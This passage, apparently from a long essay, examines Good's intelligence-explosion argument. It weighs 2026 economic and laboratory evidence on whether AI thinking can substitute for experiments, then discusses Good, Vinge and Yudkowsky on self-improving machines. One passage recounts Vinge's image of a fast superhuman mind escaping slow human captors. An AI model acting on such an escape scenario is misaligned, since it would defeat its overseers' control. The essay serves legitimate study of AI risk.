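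Yudkowsky answers that intelligent agents find ways round bottlenecks, and that this is why the world economy kept growing instead of running out of wheat in the year 1200. A cleverer designer might, for example, design a machine that needs no more electricity than the last one. Economic history shows that people often get round bottlenecks, but not that they do so quickly, since an economy that grows by 3 per cent a year takes 23 years to double.

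### What the two sides dispute

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that experiments are necessary and that intelligence is useful. Kelly expects AI to speed up science, and Yudkowsky's imaginary researchers still run experiments. They disagree about how far better thinking can make up for experiments that are few or slow.

One number captures the disagreement. Let w be the fraction of the waiting for experiments and equipment that remains once the machine has chosen better experiments, or found ways to do without them. With e again for the share of the time that people spend waiting, and s for the speed of the machine's thinking compared with theirs, the project speeds up by a factor of:

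1 / [(1 − e)/s + e × w]

In the earlier example, where people wait half the time and the machine thinks a thousand times as fast, the factor is 2 if w is 1 and about 180 if w is a hundredth. For Yudkowsky's guess of 50 to be right here, the researchers would have to cut the waiting to about a twenty-sixth. Kelly's cells suggest that w is near 1 for much of biology, whereas a designer who can calculate the flow of air round a propeller may need only a few of Durand's 48 models. Neither example gives w for designing an intelligent machine.

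## What measurements of AI research show about thought and experiment

AI research is the closest thing to the machine design Good had in mind, so it is the natural place to look for the missing number. AI systems can do more and more of the thinking, but experiments still need computing power. Whether better thinking can make up for scarce experiments depends on how fast AI would improve with much more thinking but the same computing power.

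Nobody has run that experiment, but economists have tried to infer its result from the history of the leading laboratories. In 2026, several laboratories also published figures on how much their own AI systems help them.

### The return to research effort

Software efficiency is how much AI a laboratory gets out of a given amount of computing power. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measure it by the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed standard. Matching GPT-2, a language model from 2019, took one seven-hundredth of the computing power in 2026 that it took in 2019. Efficiency therefore doubled about nine and a half times in seven years, or once every nine months.

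The return to research effort is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose researchers have put 1,000 person-years into a field and then put in another 1,000. With a return of 2, efficiency doubles twice, to four times its old level. With a return of 1 it doubles once, and with a return of ½ it rises by about 41 per cent.

A return above 1 matters once AI systems do the research. If a program becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many copies, doubling the number of researchers. But each doubling takes more work than the last because the easier ideas have already been found. The table shows which effect is larger. It starts with 1,000 artificial researchers and 1,000 researcher-years of past work, and for simplicity the new copies start work only when a doubling is complete.

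| Return | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 3 years | 6 years | 12 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2 | 5 months | 3½ months | 2½ months |

With a return of ½, total effort has to quadruple for efficiency to double. The first doubling requires another 3,000 researcher-years and the second another 12,000, so the second takes longer even with twice as many researchers. With a return of 2, infinitely many doublings would take about 17 months in total, which is again a "speed explosion".

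The table includes only the extra copies that better software allows. Better software also makes each copy more capable, but there is no agreed way to calculate how many ordinary researchers one cleverer researcher is worth.

### What past software progress suggests

In *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training efficiency in computer vision, the field with the best data, doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling in the number of researchers. At that rate, each doubling in the table would take 18 per cent less time than the one before. The evidence from other kinds of software is mixed.

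Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used the same measure in a 2025 report for Forethought on whether automating AI research would cause a "software intelligence explosion", meaning one that needs no new hardware. They assumed that AI had completely taken over AI research, and concluded that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite both this report and Epoch AI's work as evidence that software progress does not speed up by itself with a constant human staff. Any acceleration would have to come from the growing number and ability of the artificial researchers.

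Estimates of this kind overstate what the researchers contributed if they leave out computing power. Laboratories were buying far more of it for experiments while the number of researchers grew.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, shows how large the error could be. It puts the yearly growth rate at a leading laboratory at about 1.1 for software efficiency, 0.85 for research labour and 1.3 for research computing power. If labour deserved all the credit, the return would be 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3. Suppose instead that computing power deserves two-thirds of it. The combined inputs then grew at:

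(⅔ × 1.3) + (⅓ × 0.85) = 1.15

The return to both inputs together is 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96. If only labour doubles, efficiency doubles only a third as many times, and the return falls to 0.32. The same history can therefore put the return above 1 or far below it, depending on how much of the progress came from experiments. The post suggests giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets, which would measure the contribution of experiments directly. Until somebody does that, the estimated return to labour alone depends on the two-thirds share credited to experiments.

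### The elasticity of substitution

Giving computing power a fixed share of the credit also assumes something about how well thinking can replace it. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If K is computing power and L is research labour, and the two matter equally at the start, the usual formula for research output is:

(½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 1, this becomes √(KL). The table shows how much research output grows when computing power stays fixed and labour increases.

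| Elasticity (σ) | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no increase | no increase |
| ½ | 1.98 times | just under 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between thought and experiment is below 1, more thinking can raise output only up to a limit, because every idea still needs a test and the laboratory can run only so many. At an elasticity of ½, for example, no amount of thinking can more than double the output. Above 1 there is no limit, since enough careful thought can replace almost any number of tests.

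In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu use the elasticity to work out when an explosion would happen if an AI system could replace human researchers perfectly and the hardware stayed fixed. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion happens when the return to research effort is above 1. If it is below 1, an explosion requires each improvement to make the next one so much easier that a constant human staff would have set off an explosion anyway. They find that fairly implausible, and nothing in the history of software suggests it.

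### Four laboratories, two answers

To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations of labour and computing power at four companies: DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. They assumed that a company tries to do its research as cheaply as possible, so when researchers become more expensive relative to computing power, it uses more computing power per researcher, as far as one can replace the other. The elasticity measures how strongly it responds. If the relative price of researchers doubles, a company doubles its computing power per researcher if its elasticity is 1 and doesn't change it if its elasticity is 0.

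Wages at these companies rose while the price of a calculation fell steeply, and computing power per researcher rose greatly. Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, which means that when the price of researchers relative to computing power doubles, a company uses about six times as much computing power per researcher. If this estimate is right, computing power is a good substitute for researchers' thinking, and an intelligence explosion through software alone would be possible.

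The second estimate of the elasticity is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero implies that extra thinking adds nothing without extra experiments.

The two estimates use the same data but define an experiment differently. The first counts raw computing power. The second counts how many experiments a laboratory could run at the size of its largest models, on the theory that a technique that helps a small model may not help a large one. Suppose a laboratory's research computing power grows from 1 unit per researcher to 1,000, while the computing power needed to train its largest model grows from 3 units to 3,000. By the first measure, each researcher has a thousand times as much to experiment with. By the second, nothing has changed, because each researcher can still run a third of a full-size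 experiment. Calculations got cheaper relative to researchers, but full-size experiments got more expensive, and companies did not respond by replacing experiments with people.

Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two. The first has better data behind it. But if raw computing power were the right measure, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the estimate, and doing so lowered it from 2.58 to about zero.

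That would be a strong reason to prefer the second estimate if its data were sound, but they are not. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power. They took a ratio from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments, whose effect they want to measure. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The second equation explains 98 per cent of the variation in the data, but this is weaker evidence than it appears, because setting research computing power at a third of training computing power puts the same quantity on both sides of the equation.

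The staff numbers also include people who do no research, and many of the wages are guesses from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu tried several variations and report that the results stayed qualitatively the same. This is true of the second estimate, which was never far above zero. But the first fell to 1.49 when they used only the years from 2020, and when they calculated the price of computing power differently it fell to 0.89, which is below the critical value of 1.

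### Two models from 2026

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating researchers as interchangeable. If they were, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates the efficiency of AI systems, meaning how much research they do per unit of computing power, from their capability, meaning the share of research tasks they can do. Both have to grow fast enough for an intelligence explosion, because the tasks that only people can do would limit progress if only efficiency grew, and the same computers would have to be spread over more tasks if only capability did.

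More capable AI can greatly increase research output. In Tadepalli's model, if AI could do half of all research tasks and had unlimited computing power, the same human staff could produce about six times as much research. If AI could do nine-tenths of the tasks, the staff could produce about 370 times as much, because they would all be working on the remaining tenth.

Tadepalli estimates the growth of capability from tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that a model can complete half the time. For the best models, this task length has doubled every four to seven months. The resulting return is 3.45 for capability, well above 1, but only 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. On the simple assumptions of the earlier table, a return of 1.07 makes each doubling about 4 per cent quicker than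 the last, so the tenth would still take about two-thirds as long as the first. Each doubling would take 2.3 times as long as the one before at the low end of the interval, and about a third less time at the high end.

When Tadepalli drew values at random from the plausible range of every input, an explosion followed in 49 per cent of cases, which is close to not knowing whether one would happen. An explosion never followed when efficiency grew slowly (the lowest fifth of the draws), and followed in 85 per cent of cases when it grew fast (the highest fifth). Better data on how fast efficiency is growing would settle more of the question than better data on all the other inputs combined.

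However, Tadepalli's model includes only the computing power that runs the artificial researchers, not the computing power for experiments. We can therefore use it to study whether machines' thinking can replace people's thinking, but not whether thinking can replace experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues include experiments among the possible bottlenecks, along with human labour, data and the computing power for training and running models. They quote Good's famous sentence as an example of the view that fully automating AI research is enough for an explosion, and reply that an explosion may not follow if ideas get harder to find or something else slows the process. This is a fair criticism of the sentence, although Good assumed more than automation. They call research automatable when AI can match human researchers at the same cost, whereas Good's machine far surpasses human researchers.

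Their own calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or computers, each one-point rise in the index has to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate from engineers' reports that the figure has been about 9 per cent since AI systems began to write and run code on their own. Over ten points, research becomes 2.4 times as productive at 9 per cent a point, compared with four times at 15 per cent. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and add that the 9 per cent figure seems to be rising.

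### What the laboratories reported

Google DeepMind's figures from the autumn of 2026 show that AI can write most of a laboratory's code and still need substantial human help. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the company's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model puts AI's share of its production code at over 75 per cent. But people still had to repeatedly guide or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes.

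In an interview published on 29 November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, named recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors, as a major reason for the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International links this to a faster launch schedule, with four Gemini 4 models released between 13 October and 18 November. But a company can release models more often without improving them faster. Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, also planned to spend nearly 205 billion dollars on infrastructure in 2026, so some of the gain may have come from more computing power. Even if AI helped a great deal, progress may not have sped up, because the remaining improvements may have been harder to find.

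Faster coding can speed up research only so far, just as faster thinking can when experiments are slow. A reader commenting on a post by METR's Thomas Kwa supposes that coding takes half of a researcher's time and that research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even instant coding could then only double output. A laboratory that produces many times as much code as before must be using much of it for something else, such as testing ideas that previously weren't worth the effort.

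OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of their own. Before June, the agents had worked less than the people. Each active experimenter was also running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that it also had much more computing power by then, so the extra experiments are not evidence that thinking replaced computing. It describes computing power as a limit on progress that may become more important as AI removes others.

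A change in OpenAI's security rules gives some indirect evidence of this. In August the company found early signs that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking, and new restrictions forced researchers to cut back their experiments with it. The computing power used for Astra's reinforcement learning, one kind of training, fell by 59 per cent in a week. Experiments on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing power within the same week. Yudkowsky argued that laboratories which close overnight cannot be very short of instruments. By that test OpenAI is short of computing power, because researchers quickly found a use for what became free. The test is not conclusive, though, because a company that has paid for expensive chips will keep them busy even with experiments of little value.

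### Anthropic's acceleration

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from Anthropic. In August 2026, the company reported publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In a private version of the same report, its central estimate was just below 2.

Anthropic then let a small team from METR examine its data for eleven weeks. METR concluded in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and notes that the acceleration is hard to see without Anthropic's unreleased models. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about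 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2, AI would have contributed 0.8 of the increase and other changes 0.2.

METR's figure depends much on the method. Lorica reports that different ways of analysing the test scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The tests also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, and AI systems may be improving faster at these than at other work.

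METR is confident that AI progress sped up by more than faster growth in training computing power can explain. This is the closest thing to evidence that more thinking can speed up AI research by itself, but it does not show what would happen if computing power were fixed. Computing power was still growing, and the finding is compatible with it limiting progress at a somewhat faster pace.

METR also saw no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is the hardest for outsiders to check. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and Mowshowitz notes that the removed parts included the analysis of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Still, METR had no obvious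 reason to exaggerate, and Mowshowitz reports that its staff had not expected a substantial acceleration.

In August 2026 a METR note, *How much has discovery accelerated?*, found no appreciable acceleration in the public record of algorithm optimisation, although the discovery of mathematical results and of software security flaws had accelerated. METR found this puzzling, because a simple AI system had improved on the best known solutions to all five optimisation problems that one group tried in January, at trivial cost. One explanation is that laboratories keep their best improvements secret. Another is that many improvements to AI need expensive training runs, while a proof needs no experiment and a security flaw needs only a quick one. The contrast fits both explanations, so it is weak evidence for either.

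### From these researchers to Good's machine

Almost all of this evidence comes from human researchers, or from AI systems that need people to direct them. At OpenAI, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and the agents did very little of the high-level planning. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reports that early evidence from Epoch AI's InnovationEval test indicates that AI cannot yet do so. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure, so Owen's finding may soon be out of date.

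Good's machine would by definition surpass people at every intellectual activity, which would remove some of the obstacles. No research task would be left that only people could think through, so Tadepalli's condition on capability would no longer matter. The condition on efficiency would still apply, but the estimate of 1.07 is too uncertain to show whether it would be met. A cleverer researcher might also find improvements that people would miss, and get a higher return from the same effort than people ever have. None of the estimates rule this out, since they all describe the returns that people got.

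The estimates of the elasticity may be even less informative about such a machine. Whitfill and Wu account for researchers' ability to learn about large nets from small ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result accurately, a laboratory can run a thousand such tests with the computing power that one full-size test needs. They treat this skill as constant, as it would be if AI systems were no better at it than people. But predicting a large result from a small test is an intellectual activity. If an ultraintelligent machine needed tests only a tenth the size of those people need, it could run ten times as many on the same computers, and its thinking would replace nine-tenths of the computing power that people need for each test.

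How far thought could replace experiment depends on the neural networks as well as on the machine designing them. If the effects of some improvements don't appear in small networks, even a perfect researcher would have to test those improvements at full size. Nobody knows how common such improvements are, and we can't work it out from AI companies' spending or their reports of faster coding.

These measurements don't support the strong reading of Good's design premise, on which thought alone is enough. OpenAI's researchers are running more experiments as they use AI more, and the company thinks that computing power may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink. The weak reading has much more support. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI systems far less capable than Good's machine already do enough of the work of designing AI to speed it up noticeably.

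Most of these studies also hold computing hardware fixed, which Good did not. He expected a machine to improve itself partly by acquiring new equipment. Cunningham and colleagues describe how this could happen through the economy, with better AI raising output and the extra output paying for more computing power. An elasticity well below 1 would then limit an explosion to the speed at which people and machines could build chip factories and power stations, but would not prevent it.

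## Three readings of what Good expected of later machines

Good's 58-page paper is about the first ultraintelligent machine, and only one sentence in it directly addresses how later machines might work. In the introduction, he says that ultraintelligent machines will design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" A few of his other remarks bear on the subject less directly.

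On one reading, Good expected later machines to work on new principles that the first did not use. On another, he expected refinement, meaning faster, larger or cheaper versions of the first machine. On the third, he expected later machines to be better but took no view about how. The difference matters because refinement depends mostly on the supply of parts, while new principles depend on discoveries that nobody has made yet.

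### What Good meant by "principles"

"Principle" can mean anything from a law of physics to a trick of design. Good uses the word in the monograph for both rules of reasoning and ways of working. For example, he calls the parallel search in his imaginary library the "is-there-a-doctor-in-the-house" principle.

The sentence before his question also suggests that "principles" means ways of working. There he predicts that the first machine will contain a vast artificial neural net, and that his theory of subassemblies will partly explain its behaviour. He then declines to guess about later machines, which most naturally means he won't guess whether they will use neural nets and subassemblies at all. A little further on, he distinguishes the "parameters" of the first machine from its "design philosophy", and "principles" seems to belong with the philosophy. Changing the number of synapses per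 neuron would change a parameter, whereas replacing the net with something else would change the philosophy.

After the question he adds, "But probably Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image." In Greek theatre, a deus ex machina was a god whom a crane lowered onto the stage to resolve the plot, and Good reverses the verse in Genesis in which God makes man in his own image. On a quick reading, the sentence may seem to predict that ultraintelligent machines in general will resemble people, which would support refinement.

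But it is Man who builds this machine, and Good has just said that machines will design all the later ones. People could still construct what a machine had designed, as the Science Museum constructed Babbage's engine, but they would be following somebody else's drawings, not constructing it in their own image. The phrase fits only a machine that people design, which is the first one. Good's conclusions support this reading, since a passage there about the first machine says that analogies with the human brain and intellect will partly suggest the design of "the machine". The word "But" marks a contrast between later machines, whose workings Good cannot guess, and the first, which he can guess will work somewhat like a person.

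### A language that might need a machine to invent it

The case for new principles begins with Good's wording. He asks what principles the machines will devise, which takes for granted that they will devise some. The word "devise" also implies that they will think of these principles themselves rather than take them over from earlier machines.

Good also gives one example of something that an ultraintelligent machine might invent and people might not, a canonical language. He explains it by comparison with numbers. Some logicians define the number 3 as the class of all classes with three members, including the class of the words "Newton", "Gauss" and "Bardot". It is simpler to choose one standard class of three things to represent the number. In the same way, the meaning of a statement could be the class of all statements equivalent to it, which would be very unwieldy for a machine, or one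 statement chosen to represent them all.

A machine with a canonical language could check whether two statements meant the same thing by reducing both to standard form and comparing the results. Good thought such a language would largely solve the problem of perfect mechanical translation of technical literature, and would be fundamentally important to the theory of logical probability. But he suggested that designing it might require an ultraintelligent machine.

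He was also unsure whether such a language was logically possible. He does not say why, but the reason could be a difficulty he mentions, which is that rewording is rarely transitive. Statement A may mean practically the same as B, and B practically the same as C, while A and C differ noticeably. But if A has the same standard form as B, and B the same as C, then A must have the same form as C. So no canonical language can exactly match the ordinary idea of "meaning the same". Anyone inventing one would have to draw sharper lines between meanings than speakers do, which might well take a very unusual mind.

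A machine that compared standard forms instead of active subassemblies would be using a new principle. But Good never says that later machines would do this. He mentions the canonical language as one way to build the first machine, then prefers a neural net. He also thought it very possible that natural languages, or something more like them than like formal logic, are essential to scientific imagination. If so, a machine that thought only in a canonical language might be a poor scientist. The example shows that he expected ultraintelligent machines to be capable of inventions of this kind, but not that he expected them to build their successors on one.

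Good also knew of a case in which a new principle solved a problem that extra size could not. Hebb's theory, before Milner added inhibition to it, implied that a cortex with ten times as many neurons would only produce a single assembly ten times as large. Good uses this case to show that a machine needs some design.

Good's remark that the intelligence explosion will transform society "in an unimaginable way" is much weaker evidence, because it is about society, not machines. Society can change enormously when a familiar kind of machine becomes cheap. Computers have changed daily life since 1965 in ways that few people imagined then, though nearly all computers still carry out stored instructions one after another, as they did in 1965.

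### More of the same

The best evidence for refinement is Good's remark that a machine could improve by "acquiring new equipment", which is the only place he says how a machine might improve itself. He makes the remark in answer to the story about a machine that refuses to design its replacement. Elsewhere in the monograph, he uses "equipment" to mean hardware that costs money. For instance, he says a net with a separate connection for every pair of words would be "very expensive in equipment".

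Good also describes two ways a machine could do better than a brain by having more of what a brain has. One is a longer attention span. He puts a person's span at about 20 assemblies, or ten seconds at half a second each, and thinks a machine might manage somewhat more. The span would still be limited "for a given cost in equipment", because a longer sequence needs smaller assemblies, and beyond a certain complexity the net would be too small to handle the relationships between its concepts.

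His punched-card formula gives a rough idea of how more equipment would help, though Good did not apply it to larger nets. If the net had to keep track of 40 assemblies at a time instead of 20, each would use 1.7 per cent of the neurons instead of 3.4. In a net of five billion neurons, that would cut each assembly from 170 million neurons to 86 million. In a net of ten billion, each of the 40 assemblies would have about 172 million. So a net with twice as many neurons could hold twice as many thoughts at once, with about as many neurons for each, and it would need no new principle.

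The other improvement concerns recall. Ideally, someone trying to remember a document or a name would allow for each clue separately, then for the way each pair of clues interacts, then each group of three, and so on. Good suspected that people use only the first few of these terms. An ultraintelligent machine might use more, because it could do the arithmetic on its computer. The amount of arithmetic grows quickly, since ten clues form 45 pairs, 120 groups of three and 210 groups of four. A faster machine could therefore include more terms and apply the same method more accurately.

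Both examples concern the first ultraintelligent machine, as does Good's guess that it might cost only twice as much as a machine of ordinary ability. The examples still support the case for refinement, because if more neurons and faster arithmetic are enough to take a machine from human ability to ultraintelligence, then adding more neurons and speed could plausibly take it further.

### Does the plan matter much?

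Good sometimes writes as if a machine's design hardly mattered. He found the theory of subassemblies so natural for any large, partly random network that he was tempted to agree with W. Ross Ashby that "a very wide class of machines" might behave intelligently, given enough connections and possible states. In his 1958 lecture, Good had remarked that Ashby did not much care about the initial structure, as long as many units communicated with one another.

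In the lecture, Good also argues for random wiring. A large enough random network will contain every smaller network that the machine will ever need, whereas a designer who plans the wiring economically may leave out some that turn out to be useful. "Planning removes freedom", he says. If that is right, the way to improve a machine is to give it more units and let it learn. He later suggested, similarly, that a carelessly designed machine could match a well-designed one if it had enough components.

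But Ashby's idea also supports the case for new principles. If a very wide class of machines can be intelligent, the brain is only one member of that class, and a cleverer designer would have many others to try. Good was in any case only "tempted" by the idea, and he immediately added that machines certainly need some design.

One passage in Good's 1958 lecture looks like a direct forecast. Just before he describes the explosion, he guesses that efficient machines will "ultimately" combine a computer with partly random networks. If "ultimately" covers the machines that other machines design, then he once guessed that their architecture would be the same as the first machine's.

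Good was probably not looking so far ahead. The division of labour between the computer and the networks depends on how much of thinking the designers have analysed. An ultraintelligent designer would understand more, so it would presumably move more of the work to the computer, and a designer that had analysed all of thinking would not need random networks. Either Good meant "ultimately" to cover only the machines that people design, or he had become more cautious by the time he wrote the monograph.

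Good also seems to have expected every machine to share some principles. One is what he calls regeneration. A listener who hears a mumbled word usually remembers the word and forgets the exact sound, much as a telegraph relay replaces a worn-down pulse with a fresh one. Good argues that something like this always happens in communication, because it leaves less to store and handle. He treats understanding a statement as the last stage of regeneration, in which the listener keeps the meaning and forgets the words. Later machines would also have to limit what they store and handle, unless storage took no resources, so they would presumably work with meanings too. Good also defined reasoning as logic plus probability, and there is no sign that he expected a cleverer machine to give up either. If he expected new principles, they were probably new ways of regenerating information and reasoning.

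### "Out of all recognition"

In the second half of the sentence about new equipment, Good says that the machine could "gradually improve itself out of all recognition", which seems to suggest the opposite. Gradual improvement sounds like refinement, though a machine changed beyond recognition sounds like one that works on new principles.

The two descriptions are compatible, because one is about the size of each step and the other is about how much the steps add up to. A village can grow one house at a time into a city where a former inhabitant would get lost, even if the builders never change their methods. Gradual change can also replace one way of working with another. Suppose that a machine's net has a thousand sections, and that each week the machine replaces one of the original sections with a different kind of circuit. Each change affects only a thousandth of the net, but after about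 19 years none of the original net is left.

Neither "gradually" nor "out of all recognition" settles whether Good expected new principles. He uses "gradually" to contrast a machine that changes piece by piece, and so keeps its job, with one that designs a separate replacement. The word doesn't imply that the improvement would be slow. Only "equipment" favours refinement, and even then the equipment might be of a new kind.

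### No commitment

Good's argument requires later machines to be better, and either kind of improvement would make them so, which is the main reason for thinking that he took no view. His other mentions of later machines are just as neutral. He wonders whether people ought to dismantle an ultraintelligent machine "when it becomes obsolete", but a faster machine of the same design could make it obsolete. In 1970 he sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of which had not yet arrived. He therefore expected computers to go on replacing one another, but one generation can differ from the last in its components or in its design. The 1958 lecture describes the explosion without mentioning principles.

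Good also had a sound reason not to guess, since anyone who could say exactly which principles a future machine will discover would have discovered them already. On this reading, when he asked "who am I to guess?" he was modestly pointing out something obvious, not predicting that later machines would be strange.

This explains why he didn't say which principles the machines would use, but it explains less well why he assumed they would devise some. The reading also confuses what the argument needs with what Good expected. He could expect new principles and still give an argument that works without them, and this interpretation fits the monograph best. The idea that he expected only refinement has the least support, because nearly all the evidence for it comes from remarks about the first machine. He no doubt expected later machines to be faster and larger as well.

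Turing's decibans, a unit for weight of evidence that Good used during the war, give a rough measure of how strongly the evidence suggests he expected new principles. Suppose a writer who expected new principles would be three times as likely to ask what principles the machines "will devise" as a writer who did not. That question then adds 4.8 decibans. Suppose also that the remark about equipment is one and a half times as likely to come from a writer who did not expect them, which subtracts 1.8. The remaining 3 decibans turn even odds into odds of two to one that Good expected new principles. Another reader might choose other ratios, but a single rhetorical question probably can't justify much more confidence than this.

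### Vinge and the unknowable future

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made Good's passing admission of ignorance central to a theory. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), he argues that creating greater-than-human intelligence will be a "singularity", a point at which people have to discard their old models of the world. He thought science-fiction writers had noticed it first. They could once set their strangest stories millions of years ahead, but now they felt "an opaque wall across the future" getting closer.

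Vinge quotes Good's famous passage and adds the forecast from Good's conclusions, but he stops just before the sentence closest to his own theme, about society changing in an unimaginable way. He says Good captured the essence of the runaway but did not pursue its most disturbing consequences. In Vinge's view, a machine like the one Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

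Good claimed less ignorance about the future than Vinge, who holds that people cannot see past the singularity at all, or can do so only by analogy. Good would not guess at the principles of later machines, and he called the change in society unimaginable, but he still imagined parts of it. He thought the machines would cause social problems and might solve them, and that people would fear them, respect them and "perhaps even" love them.

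Vinge's main analogy is with the origin of human beings. Animals adapt to a problem no faster than natural selection allows, but people can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expects machines that run such simulations at much higher speeds to bring a change just as radical. The analogy is suggestive, but it generalises from a single case. The two changes also do not quite match, since thinking ahead was a new principle, while running the simulations faster refines something people already do.

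Vinge distinguishes the two kinds of improvement more clearly elsewhere in the essay. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like a person's that runs much faster, while "strong superhumanity" is something more than added speed. He asks whether a thousand years of a dog's life, sped up, would ever add up to a human insight.

Vinge thinks even weak superhumanity would be hard to control. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the masters, so the prisoner would have plenty of time to find a way out. He adds that such a mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, though three weeks outside would be more than 57,000 years for the prisoner.

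Good did not divide intelligence this way, and one of his remarks about chess suggests that the division may be less sharp than Vinge supposed. Good says that a large part of imagination in chess "can be reduced to routine", and that many ideas that take imagination in an amateur are routine for a master. A machine that carries out enough routine may therefore look imaginative, even to its programmer. Speed might help a machine that already had the routines of a good engineer, though it would not help the dog, which has no useful routine to speed up.

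Vinge also goes beyond Good by guessing what the new minds would be like. They would communicate at widely varying rates, some far higher than speech or writing allows. They could copy and merge parts of themselves, and their self-awareness could grow or shrink to suit the problem. Good declined to make this kind of guess about principles, and Vinge's guesses are in some tension with the idea of an opaque wall.

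Vinge also does not think that the people who cause the singularity must have found a new principle themselves. He imagines them protesting afterwards that "we were just tweaking some parameters". A series of refinements might produce a machine that worked differently from its predecessors, or at least seemed to.

### Yudkowsky and the AI that redesigns its own code

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes much more precisely how a machine might get from refinements to new principles. Its references include Vinge's essay but nothing by Good. It proposes a "seed AI", an AI designed to understand, modify and repeatedly improve itself. Good's machine would learn by changing the strengths of its connections, and might buy more equipment. A seed AI would also read and rewrite its own program.

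Good had come near this idea in a 1958 lecture. He said that an organisation learns if it uses experience to improve its procedure for achieving its aim. Its method of improving that procedure is itself a procedure, "of type II", which the organisation can also learn to improve, "and so on". A chess player learns in the first sense by studying openings and in the second by finding a better way to study. Good used the distinction to speculate about the layers of the cortex, but did not mention it when he discussed the explosion a few pages later.

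Yudkowsky calls a process weakly self-improving if the thing that makes the improvements stays the same. Human culture is an example, because knowledge has grown faster and faster while brains have hardly changed. A process is strongly self-improving if its results also improve the thing that makes the improvements. Yudkowsky says such a process has no counterpart in nature, so nobody can work out from the history of culture how fast it would go.

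He divides an AI's growing understanding of its own program into four stages.

| Stage | What the AI understands | What it can do to its program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The code alone | Make the code run faster without changing the method |
| 2 | What each piece of code is for | Replace a method with another that serves the same purpose |
| 3 | How a piece of code helps it to think | Invent and test new methods |
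| 4 | How all the parts together produce intelligence | Add a process that contributes to intelligence in a new way |

The first stage is pure refinement, and the fourth is a new principle in the sense that matters for Good. The stages between them show that refinement can lead gradually to a new principle, which also fits the phrase "out of all recognition". Yudkowsky points out that an AI may be able to invent a method at the third or fourth stage, but not a good one.

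An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster without changing what they do, belongs to the first stage. If a programmer runs such a compiler on its own code, the resulting compiler finishes sooner but makes exactly the same improvements as before. It is a better machine but not a better designer, so using it a second time gains almost nothing and the series stops.

Yudkowsky compares the alternative to climbing a ladder. An explosion requires that the AI can see enough possible improvements from each rung to reach the next. This is close to the condition that gains must not shrink too quickly from one generation to the next, but it adds a reason why they might not. An AI that becomes more creative, or understands its own design better, can find kinds of improvement it could not see before. Yudkowsky admits that he does not know where open-ended improvement begins,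 or how fast progress would be beyond that point.

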